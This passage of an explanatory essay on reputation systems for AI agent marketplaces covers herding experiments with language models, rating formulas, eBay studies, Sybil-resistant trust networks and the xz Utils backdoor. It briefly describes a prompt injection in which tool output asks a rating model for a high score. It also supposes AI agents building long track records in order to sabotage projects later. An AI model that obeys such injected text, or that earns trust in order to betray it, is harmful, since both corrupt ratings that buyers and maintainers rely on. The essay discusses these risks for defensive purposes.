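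Recovery also requires that people can see the less popular option. In another version of the experiment, van de Rijt offered each participant only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. The inferior option then kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Sites like Moltbook, where upvotes move a post up the feed, create a milder form of this problem.

### Music Lab with language models

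People correct false starts because many of them trust their own judgment over the count. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested whether language models do the same by repeating the Music Lab design with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

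Hashemi and colleagues used an AI music generator to create 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned about their popularity during training. The agents saw only titles and lyrics. Each agent was assigned an age, gender, country and taste in music. It first chose four of the 48 titles, then read the lyrics of those songs and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

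Each model took part under three conditions:

- **Counts hidden:** one world of 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order, without counts.
- **Counts shown:** eight worlds of 720 agents each saw the counts, with the titles still in random order.
- **Counts ranked:** eight more worlds of 720 agents each saw the counts, with the most recommended titles first.

The agents did not talk to one another, and no world could see another's counts.

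To measure how far the counts moved the results, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is a song's share of recommendations in a world with visible counts and *q* is its share with the counts hidden, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

*p* × log(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. The models' average was about nine times the figure for the original human participants when the counts were shown in random order, and about four times when they were ranked. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with random order and 3.2 times as far with ranked counts. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranked counts, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as either GPT-5 or the human participants.

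The counts also made success far less predictable. When agents saw no counts, the average song's share of recommendations differed by only 0.28 percentage points between two groups. When they saw ranked counts, the average difference was 2.4 points. The models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. The reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people, and three of them (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people when the counts were ranked.

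Much of this unpredictability came from the first few agents. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well a song's popularity could be predicted from its appeal when the counts were hidden and from its share of the first 30 agents' recommendations.

| | Correlation with appeal, counts shown | Correlation with appeal, counts ranked | Correlation with first 30, counts shown | Correlation with first 30, counts ranked |
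|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.998 |

The first 30 agents' choices can predict later ones partly because all the agents share some tastes. Shared tastes are a plausible explanation for the GPT-5 result, where the popular songs were mostly the appealing ones. They cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B with ranked counts, where later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly even though that ranking had little to do with the songs' appeal.

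More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general benchmark score and divergence was −0.85 with ranked counts and −0.55 with counts in random order, though the second figure was not quite statistically significant. Stronger models are now in use, and they will herd less if the trend holds.

Among people, popularity had moved closer to appeal in the second half, but it did not reliably do so among the language models, despite their lower susceptibility. The direction of the change varied from world to world, and with ranked counts the average change was close to zero. Each world had only 720 agents, so longer runs might still have produced a correction.

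List position cannot fully explain the herding, because every model herded even when the order was random, and most showed little preference for titles near the top of a list when the counts were hidden. Letting agents read 12 lyrics instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, so agents that inspect more options before choosing seem to depend less on the count, although they still herd.

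The comparison with people is only approximate because no human group did the same task as the models. The agents read lyrics and recommended songs, whereas people listened to recordings and downloaded them. Each world also contained copies of a single model, so a mixed population might herd less.

The task also had no right answer. Agents recommending songs to strangers have some reason to consider what others liked, and these agents gained nothing by finding the best song. An agent that can check rainfall readings against a gauge has better evidence of its own and more reason to use it. The experiment is strong evidence that visible counts can influence language models even without persuasion or pressure, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in a market for data.

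### Which counts remain informative

The cascade model is a reason to look at the order of the votes as well as the total. If the cooperative's agent can see a dated list of choices, it should give most weight to the ones made before a clear leader emerged. Even early choices may not be independent, because in the language-model experiment the second agent could already see the first one's recommendations.

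A late vote against the crowd can also be informative. In the example with tests that are right two times in three, an agent that reasons correctly would reject a seller with 2,300 endorsements only if it had an unusually good test, one that is right more than 5 times in 7, so one such rejection outweighs the entire cascade. In practice a careless agent or a rival might also vote against the seller, so the cooperative's agent should ask for the readings behind the vote.

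A site can produce better counts by hiding them at first. Bikhchandani and his co-authors note that a crowd may do better if the first several choices stay hidden until all of them are in. Suppose a market hides the count from the rainfall seller's first eleven reviewers. Each reviewer is then right 67% of the time, at most five percentage points less than if it could see the earlier choices, but the majority is right 88% of the time. A 9 to 2 vote for the seller has a likelihood ratio of 2⁷, or 128, compared with 2.5 for a cascade of any length.

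If a site has always shown its counts, its operator can measure herding with the method Muchnik and colleagues used. The operator adds a vote to some randomly chosen items, compares later votes on those items with later votes on untouched ones, and then removes the added votes. If the extra vote makes no difference, buyers can treat the later votes as more independent.

Agreement between separate populations is useful too. Suppose the seller leads in three markets whose agents cannot see one another's counts. Even if every lead results from a cascade, each has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, so their combined ratio is 2.5³, or about 15.6. The cooperative's confidence would rise from 70% to about 97%, compared with 85% for a lead in one market.

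This calculation holds only if the three populations make their mistakes independently. In the language-model experiment, groups of agents that ran the same model and saw no counts gave almost identical results, which shows only that the model's preferences were stable. If agents running one model dominate all three markets, the effective number of sources could be close to one.

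## Track records and ratings

A buyer's rating is better evidence than an onlooker's upvote, because the buyer has used the product and had a chance to find errors in it. A track record also counts failures. A record of 950 good deals out of 1,000 shows that 50 went wrong, but a total of 2,300 upvotes doesn't show how many customers were disappointed.

Suppose each report comes from a different buyer that compared the readings with its own gauge before seeing anyone else's rating.

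### From reports to an estimate

One seller of rainfall data has delivered accurate readings in 9 of 9 deals, and another in 950 of 1,000. Their success rates are 100% and 95%, but nine deals are too few to show that the first seller is better. A seller that fails in one deal out of five on average still has a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of succeeding in all nine.

The Beta rule is a simple way to allow for this:

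estimated chance of success = (successes + 1)/(trials + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a seller's chance of success on the next sale by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of sales. A seller with 9 successes in 9 sales gets 10/11, or 90.9%, and a seller with 950 successes in 1,000 sales gets 951/1,002, or 94.9%. The first seller would need a total of 18 successes with no failures to overtake the second.

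The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the buyer starts by treating every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the relative probability of each rate is *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ. This curve is called a Beta distribution, and its average is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). In effect, the buyer adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which changes the estimate a lot after nine deals but hardly at all after a thousand.

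The curve also shows how uncertain each estimate is. There is a 5% chance that the first seller's true success rate is below 74%, and the same chance that the second seller's is below about 94%. But there is also a 40% chance that the first seller's true rate is above 95%, which may justify a small trial order.

A different starting assumption can reverse the ranking. If 95% of new sellers' deals go well, a buyer might start each seller with 19 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. The estimates become 28/29 (96.6%) for the first seller and 969/1,020 (95.0%) for the second. The starting rate should come from newcomers rather than all sellers, because sellers with bad records can return under new names.

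### Cairn

The Beta rule assumes that the success rate stays the same. If all 50 of the second seller's failures came in its last 60 deals, its gauges have probably broken and 94.9% is far too high. One remedy is to give older reports less weight.

Cairn, which Chard and colleagues presented in September 2026, is a public service where agents pool their ratings of data sources, tools and other agents. An agent looks up a service before using it and rates it afterwards. Each rating has a score *s*, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and a weight *w*, which is 1 if the agent used the service and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

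For each service, Cairn keeps two totals, *α* and *β*, which both start at 1. A rating adds *w* × *s* to *α* and *w* × (1 − *s*) to *β*, so *α*/(*α* + *β*) is the Beta rule with partial successes allowed. Whatever the totals have gained above 1 then shrinks by half every three days. Cairn also pulls scores based on little evidence towards one half. If *n* = *α* + *β* − 2 is the evidence that remains, the published score is

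*c* × *α*/(*α* + *β*) + (1 − *c*) × ½, where *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3)

Cairn reports *c* as its confidence in the score. A service that nobody has rated scores 0.5 with a confidence of 0, so a buyer can tell it apart from one that many agents found mediocre. One rating of the lowest possible value lowers an unrated service's score only to 0.458.

The table applies these formulas to the two sellers, supposing that all their ratings arrive at once with full weight.

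| Record | Beta rule | Cairn score at once | After 9 days without ratings | After 30 days without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

With a three-day half-life, 1,000 deals count for about as much as one new deal after a month without activity. This may suit a web service that can break overnight, but rain gauges deteriorate over months, so for them such fast decay discards most of a useful record. A fraud also loses its weight quickly, with seven-eighths gone in nine days.

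Fast decay makes the score depend on how often agents rate a service as well as on how good it is. A flawless seller with one rating a day cannot score above 0.72, because decay leaves the equivalent of fewer than five ratings at any time. With ten ratings a day, the same seller would reach 0.95. The cooperative's agent should therefore read the confidence and the underlying ratings along with the score.

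Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations where agents chose one another, received a right or wrong answer, and left a rating. For agents that were sometimes wrong but rated honestly, the final scores were within 0.017 of the agents' true accuracy on average. Cairn detected 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then began giving wrong answers.

Dishonest raters did little harm while they were a minority. But as agents that rated every peer 0 approached half the population, Cairn flagged nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. Cliques that rated their own members highly and outsiders poorly also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Cairn's formula does not weight raters by their own standing, so it depends on an honest majority. That majority may not exist in an open registry like the one on Base, where most reviewers looked like Sybils.

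How buyers used the scores also affected how well Cairn identified liars. Chard and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 if every liar is flagged and nobody else is. F1 was 1.00 when buyers chose at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. It fell to 0.07 when buyers refused to deal with any agent below a fixed score and confidence, because they stopped using the suspect agents and so stopped producing the ratings that would have exposed them. Strict buyers protect themselves but contribute little evidence about the agents they avoid, so some buyers need to keep placing small test orders with low-rated sellers to keep the scores reliable.

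The honest raters in these simulations always knew whether an answer was right, which made rating easier than it can be in practice. A farmer without a rain gauge, for example, may not learn for weeks that the farm's rainfall data were wrong.

Cairn's search function also tends to miss services with mostly bad ratings. Chard and colleagues tested it on 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources. They searched by describing a task and checked whether the service an agent had used for it appeared in the top five results. Services with mostly bad ratings appeared 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the others, because complaints tend to resemble task descriptions less than success stories do. If the cooperative's agent searches for rainfall data and sees no warning about a seller, it should still look up that seller by name.

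### What buyers pay for a record

Human markets have used ratings for much longer than agents have. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a controlled experiment with a vintage postcard dealer who had a net score of more than 2,000 and a single negative comment. The dealer opened seven new accounts and prepared matched pairs of lots. A random draw determined which lot in each pair the dealer would sell under the established name and which under a new one. The matched lots went on sale in different weeks, and each new account had its own page design, so that buyers would not notice the connection.

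Across 198 pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more under the established name, though the 95% interval runs from just below zero to almost 20%. The same person described, packed and posted every card, so the record itself caused the difference.

The experiment measured what buyers believed, not whether they were right. In this case, the new accounts were exactly as reliable as the old one. For agents, the main implication is that a good record is worth money, so its owner has a reason to protect it and others have a reason to fake or buy one.

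In a second experiment, the researchers bought items from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each account. Across another 35 pairs, the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay, but a test this small could have missed a moderate effect.

The buyers had good reason to care. Resnick and colleagues looked at earlier eBay sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. If the seller's record was clean, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% if the seller already had one such rating. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, they found no difference. Under the Beta rule, a single failure also matters less in a longer record. It lowers the estimate from 91.7% to 83.3% in 10 deals, but by only a tenth of a percentage point in 1,000. An agent that applies the rule will take an early complaint into account, which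 those buyers apparently failed to do.

### Buyers who leave no rating

Ratings can give too good an impression even if all of them are honest. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that the average eBay seller in its data had 99.3% positive ratings. Of more than 44 million sales in October 2011, only 0.39% led to a negative rating. Yet buyers formally disputed more than 1% of sales, even though opening a dispute takes much more effort than leaving a bad rating. Some unhappy buyers may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation, since a few sellers harassed their critics.

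About 35% of buyers left no rating at all. Nosko and Tadelis suspected that this group included a disproportionate number of unhappy ones, so they divided each seller's positive ratings by all of its sales. They give an example of two sellers that look the same to buyers:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 150 |
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| No rating | 20 | 50 |
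| Positive share of ratings | 99% | 99% |
| Positive share of all sales | 82.5% | 66% |

The second measure averaged 64% across sellers and varied far more than the first. It also predicted bad experiences. Buyers who dealt with a seller in the top quarter were about four percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those who dealt with one in the bottom quarter. eBay did not show total sales, so buyers could not have used this measure to choose sellers.

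For about three weeks, eBay ranked sellers higher in search results if a large share of their sales had received positive feedback. It did this for a random tenth of its US traffic. Buyers in that group were more likely to come back to eBay than buyers who saw the usual ranking.

A deal can succeed without being rated, so 66% probably understates how often Seller B's customers were satisfied. Missing ratings, like missing upvotes, are evidence, but the cooperative's agent can use them only if it knows how many sales the seller has made. It may be able to count those sales if the seller takes payment on a public blockchain.

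Software can also rate every deal automatically. Cairn has an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that uses a small language model to rate the result of each tool call, so both good and disappointing results get rated. This creates a new way to manipulate ratings, because the model reads an excerpt of the tool's output, which could include a sentence requesting a high score. Cairn's rules assign a 0 to any such attempt, but they only work if the model recognises it.

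A track record can still be useful when some ratings are missing. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) calibrated a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, a seller's record predicts the seller's type with over 95% likelihood.

### Ratings that drift upwards

The meaning of a score can also change over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where the share of workers receiving a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Part of the increase reflected better work. To separate this from falling standards, they trained a model on early reviews to predict a review's stars from its text, then applied it to later reviews. The text had become more positive, but much less so than the stars. They estimate that lower standards caused more than half of the increase. Employers who called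 a job "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The market also asked employers for a private rating that workers would not see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public. After ten months, the market began to publish averages of the private ratings. The private ratings started rising at once, while the written reviews changed little. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the rise, because the averages did not reveal which employer had given which rating. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage workers' prospects.

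As ratings inflate, five stars becomes weaker evidence of good work, and a lower rating becomes stronger evidence of bad work. Suppose that 70% of jobs go well. At first, employers give five stars to 45% of good jobs and 10% of bad ones, so five stars has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Later, they give five stars to 90% of good jobs and 70% of bad ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. The ratio for a lower rating falls from 0.61 to 0.33, so anything below five stars becomes a clearer warning. These figures are invented, but they produce overall five-star shares of 34.5% and 84%, close to the real ones. A buyer that compares an old rating with a recent one should first check what share of sellers earned that score at the time.

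It is unknown whether agents will inflate their ratings in the same way. An agent may not feel awkward about criticising a stranger, but a language model trained on human reviews may have picked up human leniency, and an owner may instruct it to be generous to business partners. Cairn ties each score to a written description of observable behaviour, so the standard does not rise with the market average. Asking for plain measurements would leave even less room for leniency, because a statement such as "the reading was 4 mm too high" means the same thing every year.

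### Two reasons why a record predicts conduct

A seller's record may predict good conduct because it reflects something lasting, such as well-placed gauges or a firm rule against deceiving customers, which the seller will probably still have tomorrow. Alternatively, the seller may behave well to protect its future income. The explanations lead to different predictions about a seller that is about to close, because its gauges will still work but it will have no future income to protect.

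With AI agents, the owner is usually the one concerned about income. The language model may not have access to its own rating or be motivated by future sales, but the owner, who chooses the model and writes its instructions, generally knows the rating and cares about sales.

A simple calculation shows when future income is enough to keep a seller honest. Suppose each honest deal earns a profit of 1, and the seller values each later deal at 0.95 times the one before it. This discount factor covers both impatience and the chance that the business will end. All the deals after today's are then worth

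0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19

Suppose cheating adds a gain *g* to today's profit but ends all future business. With a discount factor of 0.95, cheating is profitable if *g* exceeds 19 times the normal profit per period. The threshold is 99 times with a discount factor of 0.99 and 1 times with 0.5, so an owner who expects to abandon an agent soon has little reason to keep it honest.

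The limit also drops if the punishment is uncertain or incomplete. If buyers expose only one cheat in ten, the expected loss falls from 19 to 1.9, and cheating is profitable once the gain exceeds that. If an exposed seller can start again under a new name and expects to earn 15 that way, the limit falls to 4.

A seller can exploit this by building a record on small deals and then cheating on a large one. Suppose the rainfall seller earns $1 per deal and could gain at most $10 by cheating on a usual order. A principled seller and a purely self-interested one will both deliver as promised, even over a thousand such deals, so the record barely helps to tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is about 1). If the cooperative then pays $500 in advance for a season of readings, the self-interested seller gains far more by disappearing than the $19 it gives up.

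The cooperative can avoid this by paying for one day at a time, which keeps the gain from cheating small. It can also look for earlier deals in which the seller had as much to gain. One past order that the seller delivered when it could have kept $500 without delivering is better evidence about a $500 order than a thousand small ones. But some gains from cheating come from outside the market. If a grain trader would pay the seller $5,000 for the cooperative's harvest plans, keeping the rainfall orders small does little to protect the cooperative.

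### When a better reputation increases the temptation

The profit per deal is fixed in this calculation. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better reputation brings in more business, which raises both what a seller can steal today and the fees it would lose by stealing. An honest seller earns a fee *f* on each dollar customers entrust to it, while a dishonest one takes a share *θ* of those dollars and continues with a worse reputation.

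If reputations change slowly and sellers post no bond, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of receiving the fee in this period and every later one, so it makes the same comparison as the limit of 19. In the study's main example, a cheat takes 70 cents of each dollar and an honest seller earns 6 cents. With a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is $1.20, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. With a factor of 0.9, it is 60 cents, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. A high rating can thus be a reason for either more or less confidence, depending on how much the seller values future business.

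Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically to compare two punishments for cheating: having to start again under a new name with almost no reputation, and keeping the same name but receiving a bad rating. Cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations under the first punishment, because a seller with a long record loses little from one bad rating.

The Beta rule has the same weakness. If a seller with 1,000 successes in 1,000 deals then steals once, its estimate falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the same drop as for one late delivery. The cooperative's agent should record proven fraud separately from ordinary errors and let a fraud record override the average.

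The model also predicts that sellers that stay honest put in less effort as their score rises, because further improvement brings in less new business, but more effort as their record grows longer. Nobody has tested these predictions on real agent markets, and the model assumes that owners calculate carefully. It also assumes that a new name starts with almost nothing, which may not be true if a seller can buy a name with a good record.

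### When the seller behind the name changes

A track record is attached to a name, but future conduct depends on who or what is using that name. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers cannot see when a firm changes hands. In this model, firms always buy and sell names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If customers believed that every buyer of a respected name was reliable, they would pay the name's owner well, which would attract unreliable buyers too.

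Trade in names also gives an owner who plans to leave the business a reason to keep doing good work until the sale. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. But the possibility of a sale also makes the record worse evidence of the current owner's type.

Owners of agents can buy and sell names in this way too, since ERC-8004 identities are transferable. An agent can also change without a sale, because its owner can switch its language model by editing one line of a configuration file. This is like replacing a business's entire staff overnight, which a business can rarely do without anybody noticing.

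A buyer can allow for hidden changes by estimating how often they happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something important behind the name changes, and that the replacement delivers accurate readings half the time. If a seller had a 95% success rate a year ago and has no ratings since, the chance that it is still the same seller is 0.95¹², or 54%. The estimated chance of accurate readings is therefore

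0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.74

The rate at which old ratings lose weight can be based on how likely the rated agent is to change. If that chance is 5% a month, a rating's weight should halve about every 13 and a half months.

If the seller publishes its model version, the buyer can get a better estimate by splitting the record at each change. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 deals took place after the seller switched models, and 15 of those went well. The whole record might give an estimate of 94.9%, but applying the Beta rule to the current version's 20 deals gives 16/22, or 73%.

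### The xz Utils backdoor

A record can also mislead when the same party has controlled the name all along. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent and effective contributor to xz, a free data-compression library. The project eventually allowed Jia Tan to change its code directly and made Jia Tan a maintainer.

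The attacker then hid a backdoor in a part of xz that several widely used versions of Linux, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, load into the program that handles remote logins. The backdoor checked for secret commands at the start of a login session. CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* dates the backdoor's discovery to 28 March 2024 and lists two affected releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

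The contributions that earned this trust were real and gave strong evidence of skill. They were weak evidence of good intentions, because an attacker who wanted to become a maintainer would have needed to make them too. Sabotaging an early patch would have gained the attacker little and probably ended the plan, while a single act of sabotage as a maintainer could expose a huge number of computers to attack. Most long-standing contributors are honest, so it was reasonable to expect more good work from Jia Tan. But it was dangerous to let that expectation replace independent checks on code that so many machines would run.

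Two years of patient work to gain access is a lot of effort for a human attacker. AI agents could make the same strategy much easier, since one owner could have them do useful work on hundreds of projects at once and wait for any project to offer more access. A project can defend itself by having someone unconnected to the contributor examine every sensitive release, however good the contributor's record is.

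The cooperative would face a similar decision if the rainfall seller, after a year of accurate readings, offered to run the irrigation pumps. That year is good evidence about its rainfall data, but the seller has never controlled equipment that could flood a field.

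## Endorsement networks

Cairn gives a liar's rating the same weight as a careful buyer's, so liars can control its scores once they outnumber honest raters. An endorsement network instead weights each endorsement by the standing of the agent that gave it. If two widely respected agents endorse the rainfall seller and 200 unknown agents endorse a rival, the seller can still rank higher. Google's PageRank algorithm applied the same idea to web pages, ranking a page higher if highly ranked pages linked to it.

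An endorser's standing depends on the standing of its own endorsers. Because this dependence is circular, an algorithm has to compute everyone's standing together.

### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, did this for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were flooding the system with decoy files. Each agent *i* counts its good deals with agent *j*, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides each result *s*ᵢⱼ by the total, so that its trust in all other agents adds up to 1:

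*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

The division stops a fraudster from boosting a friend by reporting a million good deals. It also loses information, because an agent that cheated *i* gets the same score of zero as a stranger.

Trust then circulates in rounds. In each round, every agent passes on its current trust in these proportions, except for a fraction *a*, which goes to a short list of pre-trusted agents, such as the network's designers:

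new trust of *j* = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢⱼ × trust of *i*) + *a* × *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is *j*'s share of the pre-trusted list, and is zero for everyone else. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose there are four agents, A, B, C and D. Only A is pre-trusted, and *a* is 0.2. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to C, which once sold B something useful. C and D belong to the same fraudster and give all their trust to each other.

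A starts with all the trust. In round 1 it passes 0.8 to B and receives the pre-trusted share of 0.2. In round 2, B sends 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576 back to A and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064 to C.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0.776 | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0.315 | 0.621 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| Final | 0.472 | 0.377 | 0.084 | 0.067 |

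Without the pre-trusted share, trust that reached C and D would never leave, and the fraudster would eventually hold all of it. With the share, the fraudster holds 15%, but still benefits from creating the fake account D. If C were alone and trusted nobody, EigenTrust would send C's trust back to A, and C would score 0.034. Creating D raises C's score to 0.084, although a third account would add nothing.

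In simulations where 40% of peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were bad when users chose sources at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Roughly half of that 10% came from honest mistakes. When malicious peers provided good files half the time, the share of bad downloads rose to 28%. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not stop a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth download.

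Another simulation had 20 peers, all honest. When users always downloaded from the most trusted peer available, one peer came to handle nearly every request it could answer. It was a different peer in each run, so the top position reflected luck more than merit. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing peers in proportion to their trust and reserving 10% of downloads for peers with zero trust.

### Why the starting point matters

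Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a reputation formula that treats all identities alike cannot be Sybil-proof unless it gives everyone the same score. Tang (2008) sketches the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*.

Suppose a dishonest seller ranks last among 1,000 agents. It creates a fake copy of each of the other 999 and has the fakes reproduce the original pattern of endorsements. The seller keeps its own place in both networks, which are otherwise unconnected. One of the fakes is now a copy of the top-ranked agent, with matching endorsements from endorsers who also have matching endorsements, and so on. A formula based only on the pattern of endorsements must give the two the same score, so the seller controls an identity that is tied for first place.

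The trick fails if the cooperative measures trust from its own position. The seller can include a copy of the cooperative in its fake network, but the cooperative's agent still starts from the real cooperative. Any chain of endorsements from there to the copied agents has to pass through the seller.

A useful Sybil-proof score must start from a particular agent, but that is not enough to make it Sybil-proof. EigenTrust starts from its pre-trusted agents, and the fraudster in the example still gained by creating D. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two-account attack on a version of PageRank that starts from one agent.

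Scoring each agent by the length of the shortest chain of endorsements from the buyer does resist fake identities. A fraudster's fake accounts can only extend chains that already reach the fraudster, so they cannot shorten the chain between the fraudster and the buyer. But this score ignores how many separate chains lead to a seller, which an honest seller would want counted.

### Maximum flow

The maximum flow method counts separate chains of endorsements while limiting how much fake identities can raise a seller's score. It treats each endorsement as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust one agent places in another. The seller's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the buyer through all the pipes at once.

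Suppose the cooperative trusts a neighbour up to 50 units and a grain mill up to 30. The neighbour trusts the rainfall seller up to 20, and the mill trusts the seller up to 40. The neighbour's route can carry 20 and the mill's route can carry 30, so the seller's score is 50.

A cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the buyer from the seller. The largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. If the only connection between honest agents and a fraudster's accounts is one pipe with a capacity of 5, that pipe is a cut, and none of those accounts can score above 5. The fraudster can't raise this limit by adding thousands of accounts and connecting them with high-capacity pipes, because any flow between them and the honest agents must still pass through that one pipe.

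Although this protects each score, Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker can still gain without limit by creating more identities, because the formula calculates each score separately. If 100 fake sellers each score 5 and the cooperative is willing to risk $5 on any seller with that score, it could lose $500.

The credit limits in *AgentValve*, released in October 2026, close this gap. Each pending payment reserves capacity along its route, so 100 fake sellers behind a $5 link must share that $5. Jianting Zhang of Purdue University, Aniket Kate of Purdue and the blockchain company Mysten Labs, and Zhongtang Luo of Google designed AgentValve.

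Reserving capacity creates the risk that a hostile buyer will use up the credit between honest agents by leaving false complaints. The buyer must first pay honest sellers and give them good feedback. *AgentValve* also limits the number of links in a route. If the limit is five, every $100 the buyer pays honest sellers can destroy at most $400 of credit between honest agents. A rival might still think the attack is worth the money.

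The system is also expensive for small purchases. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs about 4 to 21 cents, while the median x402 payment in 2026 was one cent. The cooperative might use *AgentValve* to buy a season of readings, but not a single one.

### Payments as endorsements

All these methods need a source of endorsements. Praise is easy to fake, so some designers treat payments as endorsements instead. In *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (October 2025), Shi and Joo of Operator Labs proposed TraceRank, which passes reputation from buyers to the services they pay. They intend it to become part of a search system for x402 services.

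TraceRank first gives some accounts a seed score based on outside information, such as trading performance or social media activity. New accounts with no such information get zero. Its formula amounts to

score of a service = its own seed + *α* × weighted average of its payers' scores

where *α* is a constant between 0 and 1. Each payment adds log(1 + its value in dollars) to the payer's weight, and this contribution fades as the payment gets older.

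Shi and Joo give the example of a spam service that promises free tokens and attracts $1 payments from 10,000 new accounts, while a useful background-check service receives $5,000 from 50 experienced traders. The spam service receives more payments and more money, but its TraceRank score is zero because all its payers have zero scores.

Because the formula takes an average, a service with one reputable payer can score as high as a service with 50. A rival can also lower a service's score by paying it from new accounts. If the 50 traders paid $100 each, their payments would have a total weight of 50 × log(101), or about 231. A rival could match that weight with 333 recent payments of $1 from new accounts, which would halve the service's score. Shi and Joo published no test results and left comparisons with simpler rankings to future work.

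### Anduin

In *Anduin* (November 2026), Ramji, Zeng and colleagues tested a different approach on real payments. Their data cover 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They did the research at Circle, which benefits if agents use x402 more because it issues USDC, the token used for most of these payments.

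Anduin starts from sellers the buyer already pays. If the cooperative buys satellite images, and other customers of the same image service also buy from the rainfall seller, trust can flow from the cooperative to the image service, then to one of those customers, and then to the rainfall seller. The capacity of each link is the amount paid over a recent period, usually 90 days.

Suppose the cooperative has paid the image service $4. One fellow customer has paid $8 to the image service and $8 to the rainfall seller, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin's three algorithms give the rainfall seller different scores:

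- **Flow** calculates the ordinary maximum flow. The cooperative's $4 link limits the total, so the score is 4.
- **Sum** lets each fellow customer use the full $4 link separately. The first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, so the score is 5.
- **Amplified flow** pools those two copies of the link into one with a capacity of $8. The larger customer can use most or all of it, and the score is 8.

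Under all three, a fraudster who spends *m* dollars at the buyer's existing sellers can score at most *m*, however many accounts it creates. Payments between its own accounts do not raise this limit, because the money still has to reach sellers the buyer knows.

To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues looked at 813 buyers who later paid a seller they had not used before. They checked how often each method had ranked that seller first, out of an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated how much a fraudster would have to spend to give a fake seller a high rank for all 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331.

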